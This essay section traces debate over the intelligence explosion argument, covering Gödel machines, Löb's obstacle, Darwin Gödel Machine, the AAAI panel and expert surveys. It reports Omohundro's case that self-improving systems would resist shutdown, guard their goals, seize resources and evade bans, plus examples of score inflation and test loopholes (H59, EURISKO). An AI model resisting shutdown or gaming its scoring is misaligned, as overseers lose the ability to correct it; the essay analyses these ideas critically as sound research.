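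### Why nobody could run one usefully

The proof searcher runs many proof-generating programs in turn and gives shorter ones more time. In phase i, it runs each program w whose assigned probability P(w) is at least 2⁻ⁱ for up to 2ⁱP(w) steps. If a program w would find a proof in f steps, the searcher finds one within roughly f/P(w) steps. For a given program, 1/P(w) is a constant, so the method is optimal up to a constant factor.

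The constant can be enormous. With ten possible instructions, a program 20 instructions long has a probability of 10⁻²⁰. The searcher would need about 10²⁰ steps before it ran the first step of that program. At a billion steps a second, this would take over 3,000 years.

Schmidhuber answered that the machine can rewrite the searcher and so remove the delay. But it has to find the first useful rewrite with the slow searcher, unless its designers supply axioms that allow a short proof. In his example of such a case, a machine stuck in a long set-up phase can easily prove that it should stop and press a rewarding lever. Nobody has axioms that allow such a short proof for a task like designing better AI.

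Gödel's results set a further limit. Any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic cannot prove some true statements, so the machine must pass up some rewrites that would help. Schmidhuber replied that if no proof exists, "then humans cannot do much either". But engineers adopt most improvements after trying them out, without proving that they help.

Jörg Zimmermann and his University of Bonn colleagues Henze and Cremers use the name for a different concept in *Gödel Agents in a Scalable Synchronous Agent Framework*. They define a Gödel agent as the most flexible and self-improving agent for a given family of environments, one that scores well across many of them. The definition specifies the result that a self-improving system should reach and leaves open how to get there.

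### Omohundro on what self-improving systems would want

Good had considered a story in which a machine refuses to design its successor. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would tend to improve themselves unless someone explicitly prevented it. He called such tendencies "drives", a word he meant to cover even systems with no feelings.

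Omohundro (2009) set out the argument in *AGI-08 Talk*, a ten-minute talk at the first conference on artificial general intelligence, the field that aims at AI with broad human-like abilities. The talk begins with a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. A better learning algorithm would help it in every future game, so changing its own software is one of the most valuable things it can do. It is also one of the riskiest, because a mistake that altered its goals would spoil every future game. The robot therefore has reason to study itself closely and state its goals explicitly before it changes anything.

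Omohundro then used the expected utility theorem from economics. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep paying to travel in circles. An agent that has no inconsistencies of this sort must act as if it were maximising a single utility function. Markets and evolution remove only the inconsistencies that rivals exploit, whereas a system that inspects its own design could look for all of them.

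The robot will have three further drives. It will protect its utility function, since a robot that stopped valuing chess would win fewer games. It will resist being switched off, and it will acquire resources such as energy and computers. Omohundro thought forbidding self-improvement was hopeless, because a capable system would treat the ban as an obstacle to get around, perhaps by building another machine to do the forbidden work.

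He allowed for exceptions, such as a system that adopts a taste for revenge and reveals it to deter attackers. He also considered a robot that increases the number in its win counter instead of winning games, and thought designers could avoid this by defining the goal in terms of what happens in the world. H59 had already done something similar by inflating its own score.

The Gödel machine follows Omohundro's rule about goals exactly, since it may replace its utility function only if it can prove that the new one is better by the standard of the old one. The argument is weaker for other systems, because the theorem shows only that a consistent agent acts as if it maximised some utility function, and that function could just as well favour obeying an order to shut down. Omohundro's chess robot resists being shut down only because he gave it a goal that covers all its future games and nothing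 else.

*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a critical blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, took Omohundro to be describing the kind of AI that already exists. He did say that his argument covered the designs his fellow speakers had discussed, but only once they became powerful enough. Like Good's argument, Omohundro's leaves open whether the gains would shrink with each step.

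### Hutter on speed and limits

Marcus Hutter, who had worked on the theory of ideal learning machines, asked what an intelligence explosion would consist of. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) set out to supplement Chalmers's work by defining intelligence more carefully, separating it from speed, and comparing what participants and outside observers would experience.

Speed is relative, so a speedup is noticeable only by comparison with something that has not sped up. If a whole simulated society ran a thousand times faster, along with its clocks, laboratories and surroundings, its members would notice no change. People outside would see a thousand years of its history in one year, but the slower simulation would have produced the same history.

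Hutter also considered whether intelligence has an upper bound. Some tasks clearly have one. In noughts and crosses, for example, nobody can do better than a player who never makes a mistake. His earlier model AIXI suggests what a general bound might look like. AIXI weighs every computable environment that fits its observations and chooses the action with the highest expected reward, but it generally needs unlimited computing power. Such a bound would rule out infinite intelligence but not an intelligence explosion as Chalmers defines it, because the bound could lie far above the human level.

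### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

Schmidhuber claimed that proving one rewrite useful also covers all the later rewrites that depend on it. In their 2013 draft report for MIRI, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff examined a difficulty with trusting later rewrites in this way. They studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

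Suppose a robot acts only when it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. It plans to build a faster successor that follows the same rule. It cannot predict what the successor will do, because if it could, it would have little need for one. It could instead try to reason that the successor will act only when it has proved in T that the action is safe, so the action will be safe.

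The last step requires T to show that whatever T proves is true. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 blocks it. Write □P for "T proves P". Löb showed that if T proves "if □P, then P", then T already proves P. The proof is short:

1. Using Gödel's methods, construct a sentence L that is equivalent, in T, to "if □L, then P".
2. If T proved L, it would also prove □L, because it can check its own proofs. From L and □L it would prove P. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if □L, then □P".
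3. Now assume that T proves "if □P, then P". Together with step 2, this gives a proof in T of "if □L, then P".
4. That sentence is equivalent to L, so T proves L. T then also proves □L, and from step 3 it proves P.

A system can therefore prove that its own proof of a statement would be correct only when it can already prove the statement. The robot may approve a successor's action after proving that the action is safe, but it cannot approve in advance whatever the successor will prove safe. So it might be unable to build a successor even if it would take each of the successor's actions itself.

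This problem arises even if the successor has a correct proof for everything it does, so it differs from the familiar problem that some safe changes have no proof. It also affects the Gödel machine, which cannot conclude in general that later rewrites will be useful just because it will have proved them useful. The machine could still justify particular rewrites by working out their consequences directly, as in the lever example.

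One solution is to use a series of formal systems, each of which includes the assumption that everything proved in the system below it is true. A robot that uses the tenth system can trust a successor that uses the ninth. But each generation reasons in a weaker system than its parent, and after ten generations a robot can no longer trust a successor. A more elaborate version replaces the number of remaining levels with an unspecified constant, so that all generations can use the same system. This allows further generations, but it artificially restricts what a parent can conclude from its successor's proof.

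Another option is to give up on proof. The argument for keeping it is that a self-improving system might make many changes. If each change has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the system's goals, the goals have only a 37 per cent chance of surviving a million changes. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and never corrected, so a system that could detect and reverse its mistakes would need less certainty about each change.

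The programme continued on a small scale. Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025). Such an agent does not need to prove that its successor is reliable if it can judge this highly probable. Armstrong did not show that these agents would approve similar successors. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski and his colleagues sketched basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility and use versions of updateless decision theory. Under this theory, an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before making its observations. Designers still lack a method for certifying a realistic self-modifying system.

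A separate formal argument against an intelligence explosion relies on a machine's trust in its successor. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) considers a machine that designs a successor and knows its code and that all its mathematical assertions are true. In principle, the designer can work through everything the successor would ever assert and accept it, so it knows at least as much. It also knows that the successor is consistent, which the successor cannot prove about itself by Gödel's theorem. By the paper's measure, the successor therefore cannot be more intelligent than its designer.

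The conclusion is weaker than it first appears because the argument covers only what a machine could eventually know, not how long it would take. A successor that reached the same theorems a million times faster would matter a great deal. The argument also does not apply to a designer that had tested its successor without proving it truthful, or to several machines that collaborated on the design, an exception the paper itself allows.

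### How much refereed work there was

Lenat published his results in *Artificial Intelligence*, a leading journal in the field. Schmidhuber first issued the Gödel machine as a technical report at his institute. In the 2006 version, he wrote that there had been "little work in this vein outside our own labs". Omohundro's paper appeared in the proceedings of the 2008 conference, which IOS Press published. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff refined their 20,000-word draft at two MIRI workshops and released it online without outside peer review.

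Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, surveyed the subject just after the period ended, in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015). It cites papers from established computer science venues, but many of them are about related subjects. One classifies self-modifying code used to conceal how a program works, and another sets out a research agenda for software that adapts to changing conditions. The works it cites on recursive self-improvement itself include chapters from *Singularity Hypotheses*, a 2012 collection, and a talk at the Singularity Institute's summit. Counting every paper that mentions self-modification or self-improvement would therefore greatly overstate academic interest in Good's idea.

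Yampolskiy posted the survey in February 2015 and published it as two peer-reviewed papers at that year's conference on artificial general intelligence. He later wrote in *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017) that in the survey he had weighed evidence on both sides and leaned towards a singularity happening. Refereed work on recursive self-improvement existed before 2015, but a few people wrote much of it, and after Lenat they often published at specialist meetings where the audience already took the idea seriously.

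### From proof back to testing

Researchers did not build practical systems modeled on the Gödel machine until large language models could write and edit code, and those systems dropped the requirement of proof. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a program that starts from a coding agent, a language model with software that lets it read files, run commands and edit code. Since that software is itself code, the agent can work on improving it as it would any other program.

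The program keeps an archive of agents. In each round it selects some of them as parents, and each parent modifies its own code to produce a new agent. The program tests the new agents on programming tasks, adds those that still work to the archive, and discards the rest. A change that lowers an agent's score may be a necessary step towards a better design, and the archive lets the program return to it later. This keeps the program from getting stuck at a local optimum, which the Gödel machine avoided by requiring a proof that each change was worth making.

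Testing brings back the problems that Lenat faced. A test measures only what it covers, and an agent may learn to pass it without becoming more capable, much as EURISKO won its tournaments through loopholes. Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine also cannot change how the program chooses parents or maintains the archive, and the paper leaves removing this limit to future work. Lenat had protected a small part of EURISKO's code after H59 interfered with its scoring, and keeping these parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine fixed similarly prevents its agents from changing some of how they are judged.

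*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes several related systems. Gödel Agent rewrites its own code in memory while it runs. Live-SWE-Agent also changes during use, mainly by making new tools while it works on a software problem. The Huxley-Gödel Machine scores an agent by how well its descendants perform, rather than by its own performance alone. This is closer to Schmidhuber's idea, because his proofs also had to account for the later rewrites that each rewrite would make possible.

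According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents also makes the procedure for modifying agents editable, and it has achieved gains in more than one domain. It therefore meets the definition of recursive self-improvement more fully than the Darwin Gödel Machine does. For this work to bear on Good's argument, the researchers would also have to compare successive versions of the modification procedure, giving each the same starting agent and computing budget, and see whether later versions produce larger improvements.

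## What the AI research profession thought of the argument

Only a few AI researchers worked on self-improving programs before 2015, and their colleagues rarely wrote about Good's argument. Evidence of what the wider profession thought comes mainly from a magazine issue, a professional society's panel and a handful of surveys. Most of this evidence is opinion, which other researchers cannot check when it is given without reasons.

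### IEEE Spectrum's special report, 2008

In June 2008 *IEEE Spectrum* published a special report on the singularity, which included Hanson's article on its economics. The editors mostly invited people who had neither embraced nor rejected the idea in public. Glenn Zorpette's opening essay, *Waiting for the Rapture*, described superintelligent machines producing smarter ones within weeks or days, but he aimed his criticism at Kurzweil's forecast that some people already alive would live indefinitely. He wrote that "we all know it's wrong", and complained of wild extrapolation and a poor grasp of neuroscience. Good's argument doesn't depend on the extrapolation or the neuroscience that Zorpette criticized.

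Zorpette also summarised the contributors' views. The roboticist Rodney Brooks of MIT and the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi were confident that machines would one day be conscious, but they doubted that uploading would arrive in time to save anyone then alive. The science writer John Horgan thought enthusiasts underestimated the brain's intricacy. These views concern consciousness and the brain, but a machine might still be able to design a better machine without being conscious.

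In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann objected that people arrive at the singularity by extrapolating exponential growth, and that the boldness of the conclusion makes them less inclined to doubt it. His objection applies more to Kurzweil's curves than to Good's reasoning.

Vinge, who had the last word in the issue, did discuss takeoff. In a passage that Gizmodo quoted, he imagined a research group whose experiment finally works and transforms the world within hours. He gave two reasons for thinking this possible: malicious software such as the Slammer worm can spread very fast, and early humans changed their surroundings far faster than other animals could. Both arguments are weak. Slammer copied itself without becoming more intelligent, and the human example suggests that a more intelligent species would change the world quickly, but not that such a species would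 emerge quickly.

### The AAAI panel, 2008–2009

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is a leading professional society in the field. In 2008 its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, set up a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. The 25 members included the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden and the machine learning researchers Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun. AAAI's description of the panel's task mentioned both Good's "intelligence explosion" and Vinge's singularity.

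The AAAI study's members worked in three subgroups, one on the pace of progress and the control of AI, one on shorter-term disruption, and one on ethics and law. After several months of discussion by email and phone, most of them met in private at Asilomar, California, on 21–22 February 2009. The organisers chose the site partly because biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. In July several members presented highlights at that year's international AI conference, in a one-hour public session announced in IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009).

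*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), an interim report published that August, described "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion", about a "coming singularity" and about large-scale loss of control. The panel's members still thought it worth studying how to verify the behaviour of complex systems, and some wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and distinguish different versions of it. The subgroup on control also suggested telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists felt comfortable.

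The chairs did not explain it themselves. The closest they came to giving a reason was describing AI's progress as "relatively graceful" and noting that researchers found its pace somewhat disappointing. That is a reason to expect human-level AI later, but it has little bearing on what would happen once it arrived.

According to The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), the participants generally discounted highly centralised superintelligences and the idea that intelligence might spring spontaneously from the internet. Good's argument requires neither. Horvitz told the newspaper that technologists were replacing religion, and that their ideas resonated with the Rapture, the belief that the faithful will be taken up to heaven. That might explain why the singularity appeals to people, but it doesn't show that the idea is wrong.

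The phrase "overall skepticism" also left out at least one strong dissenter, David McAllester, who chaired the subgroup on control. In a July 2009 post on the blog Computational Complexity, the theoretical computer scientist Lance Fortnow described a conversation with him. McAllester expected an "AI Chain Reaction", in which a computer improves itself and then repeats the process. He thought the singularity could happen within a couple of decades and would definitely happen eventually.

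Fortnow disagreed, claiming without evidence that people think in ways computers never can. An anonymous reader of his blog examined the argument more closely than the panel did in its published findings. The reader tried to prove that no machine can build a more intelligent one, but then noticed that the proof ignores time, a gap also found in the 2019 paper on mechanical knowing agents.

The panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman, seem never to have issued a final report. *The New York Times* expected one later in 2009. The 2012 reprint of *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, in the collection *Singularity Hypotheses*, still described it as not yet issued. A 2026 copy of AAAI's page on the panel links to the interim report and the slides from the public session, but to nothing later.

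### Was the panel's scepticism justified?

Outside critics complained that the panel had published nothing to justify its position, and judging by the published record, they were right. In a reply printed with the 2012 version, the computer scientist Itamar Arel said he thought the report reflected the field's disappointment at the lack of a breakthrough. He thought one might come fairly soon, and that dismissing human-level AI could prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions". His reply is mostly about whether human-level AI will arrive. In a second reply, Vinge picked out points of agreement, including the value of better collaboration between people and machines.

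The panel's defenders could say that anyone who predicts something unprecedented has to make the case for it, and that the case was still incomplete in 2009 because Chalmers had not yet published his proportionality thesis. They could add that asking for a better definition was a sensible response to a vague hypothesis, and that the members knew from experience how often a promising program stops improving, as EURISKO did. They could also defend the panel's proposal to study how to verify the behaviour of complex systems as useful whether or not an intelligence explosion was likely.

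This defence supports withholding judgement, but the subgroup wanted to tell the public that an intelligence explosion was unlikely. Horvitz and Selman wrote that technical work would probably improve understanding of how likely one was, and nobody had yet done that work.

The members' expertise may also have been less relevant than it seemed. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that experts disagree about whether AI will transform society largely because they hold different assumptions about how technology develops over time. Knowing how to build a planning program or a speech recogniser helps in judging whether a particular kind of program is likely to keep improving, but it does not settle which of those assumptions are right. The members' views therefore deserved some weight, and would have deserved more if they had written down their reasons. On the scale of engagement,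 the published scepticism is a stated opinion.

### Müller and Bostrom's survey, 2012–2013

The philosophers Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked four groups when they expected "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They also asked how likely it was, assuming HLMI would exist, that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years after that, and within thirty. A short version of the results appeared in 2014.

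| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance of HLMI | Median chance of superintelligence within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 10% | 60% |
| Participants in two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 15% | 90% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 5% | 55% |
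| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 5% | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 10% | 75% |

Müller and Bostrom concluded that experts expect superintelligence less than thirty years after high-level machine intelligence. The most-cited authors gave this only a 50 per cent chance. The combined estimate was 75 per cent, higher than the median in three of the four groups, because 42 per cent of the replies came from the conferences on artificial general intelligence, whose participants were committed to pursuing human-level AI directly. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences that the first two groups came from, and they put their names on the questionnaire.

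Survey results also depend on who chooses to reply. If 30 out of 100 researchers expect superintelligence soon, and 60 per cent of them answer a survey but only 20 per cent of the others do, the respondents will include 18 who expect it and 14 who do not. The survey will then show 56 per cent of respondents holding a view that 30 per cent of the profession holds. The overall response rate in this example is 32 per cent, close to the one that Müller and Bostrom achieved.

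At least one sceptic, the philosopher and prominent AI critic Hubert Dreyfus, refused to take part. He told Müller and Bostrom that "any discussion of imminent super-intelligence is misguided" and that the questionnaire was biased and a waste of time. To check whether such refusals had skewed the results, they pressed 28 randomly selected non-respondents to answer, and three did. Those three replies gave no sign that non-respondents expected HLMI later than respondents did, but Müller and Bostrom acknowledged that the sample was too small for a confident judgement.

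An earlier vote, held at a 2006 Dartmouth College conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI, produced very different results. The 123 participants voted on when machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of these, 41 per cent chose "never" and another 41 per cent chose "more than 50 years". In Müller and Bostrom's survey, only 4 per cent said that the chance of HLMI would never reach 50 per cent. The voters were different people, but they were also asked about a harder task, since a machine could do most jobs without simulating every aspect of human intelligence.

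The question about superintelligence did not cover how it would come about. Someone might give a high probability to superintelligence within thirty years because they expected machines to redesign themselves, which is Good's mechanism, or because they expected human researchers to keep making progress with faster computers, which requires no intelligence explosion. The answers on two years are closer to a test of Good's conclusion. They suggest that most respondents considered a very fast takeoff unlikely, but they do not include the respondents' reasons.

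Müller and Bostrom also found a 1972 poll by the AI researcher Donald Michie of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. One question asked about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered it thought the risk negligible, most of the rest thought it substantial, and a few thought it overwhelming. Concern about losing control was therefore fairly common in the field long before the AAAI panel, although the panel's members had associated the subject mainly with the public, science fiction writers and futurists.

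### How opinion changed, 2013–2015

By 2013 the subject was on the programme of the international AI conference. *IJCAI 2013 Panel* (Bryson, 2013) describes a 90-minute session called "The Future of AI: What If We Succeed?", which included about 45 minutes of "intense but cordial" discussion. Stuart Russell of Berkeley chaired the session. The other speakers were Joanna Bryson, Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute, Thrun, and Henry Kautz, a recent president of AAAI.

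Selman described a broader change in opinion in *Intelligence Explosion: Science or Fiction?*, a set of undated slides on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies. He recalled that the AAAI panel had seen a need for careful study but no great urgency, and had found warnings from outside the field too alarmist. Five years later, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently because progress appeared to be accelerating dramatically.

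His main reason was that machine perception had begun to work after more than fifty years. Researchers had developed methods for planning and reasoning on the assumption that something else would supply information about the world, and now they could combine those methods with systems that could see and hear. He also cited the following:

- **Neural networks.** The core ideas dated from the mid-1980s but had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. Many researchers had given up on them, and the field had not predicted their success.
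- **Human data.** Large amounts of data from online volunteers and workers helped machines learn how people understand the world.
- **Money.** Companies such as Google, Facebook and Baidu were investing on a scale new to the field.

Russell made a similar point in his slides for the Institute. He argued that once a system performs well enough to be useful, small improvements are worth billions, which leads to an arms race in industry.

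Evidence supports these reasons, but only as reasons to expect capable AI sooner. Despite the title of his slides, Selman gave no new evidence on whether it would become easier for each generation of machines to improve the next. The panel's scepticism had rested at least partly on slow progress, so faster progress was enough to weaken it.

Selman found no agreement on what to do. The biologists of 1975 had faced immediate risks from particular experiments that they could contain or ban. He thought AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but that restricting underlying technologies such as face recognition would be much harder. He preferred to build in safeguards, such as provable limits on a system's behaviour or a separate module that monitors it as it runs.

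In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI and published an open letter, signed by many AI researchers, calling for research to make AI systems robust and beneficial. The letter made concern about long-term safety more respectable within the profession, but it is poor evidence of what the signatories thought of Good's intelligence explosion argument. People could support safety research while rejecting that argument, as the AAAI panel had done in 2009.

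Members of the panel also began to describe its findings differently. The chairs had reported overall scepticism about loss of control, but when the computer scientist Barbara Grosz presented the findings at the international AI conference in 2015, she mentioned "differences of opinion within AI community". Her presentation, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, was about Stanford's hundred-year programme of regular studies of AI, which Horvitz had started as a successor to the panel. The donors' list of topics for the programme included loss of control of AI systems.

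### Surveys since 2016

AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, has asked machine learning researchers directly about the intelligence explosion argument. Its question, first used in 2016, is how likely it is that, if AI systems did nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) calls this a weakened form of the argument, and reports that over half of the 2016 respondents gave it a probability above 40 per cent. That majority would include someone who gave the argument a 45 per cent chance, and so thought it more likely wrong than right. The median estimate of the chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level AI was only 10 per cent, the same as in Müller and Bostrom's survey. The two answers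 are compatible, since research could speed up tenfold without producing superintelligence in two years. Preliminary results from 2022 were similar.

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the group put nearly identical questions to 2,778 researchers in October 2023. The group ran a fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, it invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues to take part in the fourth survey. About 10 per cent responded, and the analysis covered 1,580 of the respondents.

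AI Impacts defines HLMI more strictly than Müller and Bostrom did, as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The date by which researchers gave it an even chance fell sharply after 2022:

| Survey | Year for a 50% chance of HLMI |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 2042 |

When the 2024 questionnaire asked about the automation of every occupation instead, the date was 2098. A machine that could do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job, so the 56-year gap is hard to explain as a considered forecast. The group could not fully account for it either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, treats such framing effects as a general weakness of expert surveys. It adds that surveys may attract too many researchers who are optimistic about their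 field. The 2024 sample probably also includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues AI Impacts used to compile its list.

The 2024 respondents gave a median probability of 10 per cent that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5 per cent in 2023. The profession Horvitz and Selman described was much less worried. But the figure does not measure belief in an intelligence explosion, because a researcher might instead fear misuse, or a gradual loss of control to machines that never improve themselves.

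AI researchers remain divided over whether recursive improvement and intelligence explosions are possible, how soon they might come and how dangerous they would be, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The subject is no longer marginal, since ICML, one of the largest machine learning conferences, included a workshop on recursive self-improvement in its 2026 programme.

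The publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026, according to Playtech's Romanian-language article *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 26 per cent thought recursive self-improvement already existed, another 21 per cent expected it within two years, and only 3 per cent thought it would never happen. The sample was small, and the poll's definition of recursive self-improvement makes the answers hard to compare with Good's claim. A system meets the definition if it contributes to a better version of itself that can continue the process with little human help, even if the gains shrink.

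## Philosophers on the argument

Most AI researchers who doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen never said which step of Good's argument they rejected. Chalmers, who had spoken on the subject at the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York, wanted doubters to be more exact. In his 2010 article for the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, he recast Good's paragraph as numbered premises, so that anyone who denies the conclusion has to deny at least one of them.

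### The three premises

Chalmers distinguishes three levels of ability. "AI" is a system at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs as follows:

1. There will be AI, before long, absent defeaters (the equivalence premise).
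2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters (the extension premise).
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters (the amplification premise).
4. There will therefore be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. These limits are looser than those of most advocates, who expected the whole process within a few decades. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, though he put the chance of it arriving before 2100 at over one half. He distrusted forecasts based on chip trends because he thought the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms.

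A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban on AI research or a lack of interest. The definition has to be this narrow because the conclusion would be trivially true if a defeater were anything that prevents superintelligence. Diminishing returns are not a defeater, because a machine that cannot design a much better one lacks the capacity to do so. A critic who expects returns to diminish is therefore rejecting the third premise, and the qualifier "absent defeaters" does not answer that objection.

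Chalmers gives two arguments for the equivalence premise. One, the emulation argument, is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that such a simulation would be AI. Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose had argued that no computer could reproduce human thought. Chalmers points out that both left room for the brain to be some other kind of mechanism, which engineers could then copy. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block had argued that even a perfect simulation might have no mind. Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence by behaviour alone, since a machine with superintelligent output would transform the world whether or not it was conscious. He leaves open the objection that nonphysical processes might help to drive the brain in ways nobody can emulate, though he thinks this unlikely.

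The evolutionary argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster.

Chalmers's extension premise relies on "extendible" methods, meaning methods that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction already creates human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible, because, as Chalmers notes, doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation has the same limitation, because past a certain point a better emulation is only a more faithful copy of the same brain. If emulation turned out to be the only workable route to AI, the extension premise would need separate support, and Chalmers offers only the expectation that fast or numerous emulations would help researchers find another method. Machine learning and artificial evolution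 fit the premise better, since researchers can usually improve a learning algorithm or run it for longer.

### The proportionality thesis

The amplification premise contains Good's idea. Chalmers calls the first machine above the human level AI₁, its creator AI₀, and the difference in intelligence between them δ. If every machine in the sequence can create another that exceeds it by at least δ, the sequence will eventually reach AI++. The proportionality thesis justifies each step, and he calls it the most crucial assumption in the argument.

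In his formal version, intelligence increases by a ratio. Let f(x) be the intelligence of the best system that a designer of intelligence x can create. For any more intelligent designer y, the thesis requires that

f(y)/f(x) ≥ y/x

Suppose human designers score 100 and can build a machine that scores 110. That machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than they are, so it must be able to build something at least 10 per cent better than the best they could build, with a score of at least 121. The next machine must score at least 133.1. After n generations the score is at least 100 × 1.1ⁿ, so it passes 10,000, or 100 times the human level, by the 49th generation.

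The table compares this case with two others. The first machine gains 10 points in all three.

| Generations | Each gain is half the last | Each gain is 10 points | Each gain is 10 per cent larger than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 115 | 120 | 121 |
| 5 | 119.4 | 150 | 161 |
| 10 | just under 120 | 200 | 259 |
| 50 | just under 120 | 600 | about 11,700 |

If intelligence starts at 100 points and the first gain is 10, gains that halve each generation add up to 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 20 points, so no machine ever gets past 120. With constant gains, intelligence rises without limit but takes 990 generations to reach 10,000. With growing gains, it rises faster and faster. Every machine designs a better one in all three cases, but the first ends with machines slightly cleverer than their makers and the third with superintelligence, so the argument depends heavily on the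 proportionality thesis.

The length of each generation matters too. If a generation takes a year, growing gains reach 10,000 in 49 years, which roughly fits "within decades". Constant gains take 990 years, or 50 if there is a new generation about every 18 days. Chalmers covers timing with a separate premise that machines beyond the human level will run on much faster hardware than ours, so each later step should take less time.

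Whether diminishing returns rule out superintelligence depends on how fast they diminish. If the first gain is 10 points and each later gain is a fraction r of the one before, the gains total 10/(1 − r) points. The total is 20 points when r is 0.5, 100 when it is 0.9 and 1,000 when it is 0.99. Reaching a score of 10,000 would require each gain to be about 99.9 per cent of the last, and would take about 4,600 generations. Supporters therefore need returns to diminish very slowly over a long range. Chalmers points out that the thesis need hold only for one type of system, and only until that type reaches superintelligence, which makes the supporters' case a little easier.

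Chalmers also concedes that the argument depends on how one measures intelligence. If it succeeds on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. Scores of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 become 2, 3 and 4 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, where each increase is proportionally smaller than the last. He responds by allowing only scales that agree with intuitive judgements of intelligence. But people have few intuitions about whether one superhuman machine is twice as intelligent as another.

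Chalmers gives a second version of the argument for readers who reject general intelligence altogether. He replaces intelligence with a capacity G that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, and a capacity H that people care about, such as scientific reasoning. H need not rise in proportion to G, as long as a large enough rise in G always brings some rise in H. For instance, if G grows by 10 per cent per generation and must rise a thousandfold to bring a hundredfold rise in H, the process takes 73 generations, compared with 49 if H rose in proportion to G. This version needs no single measure of intelligence, but G still has to satisfy the proportionality thesis.

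Chalmers offers little evidence that anything satisfies it. He suggests that a 10 per cent gain in the relevant abilities would probably lead to breakthroughs worth more than 10 per cent. His example is that a relatively small difference in design ability between Turing and an average human made the difference between a computer and "nothing of importance". He adds that designers stuck at a local optimum can jump to a distant, more promising design instead of improving in small steps. He also says that a modest gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would still have some of the effects of an explosion.

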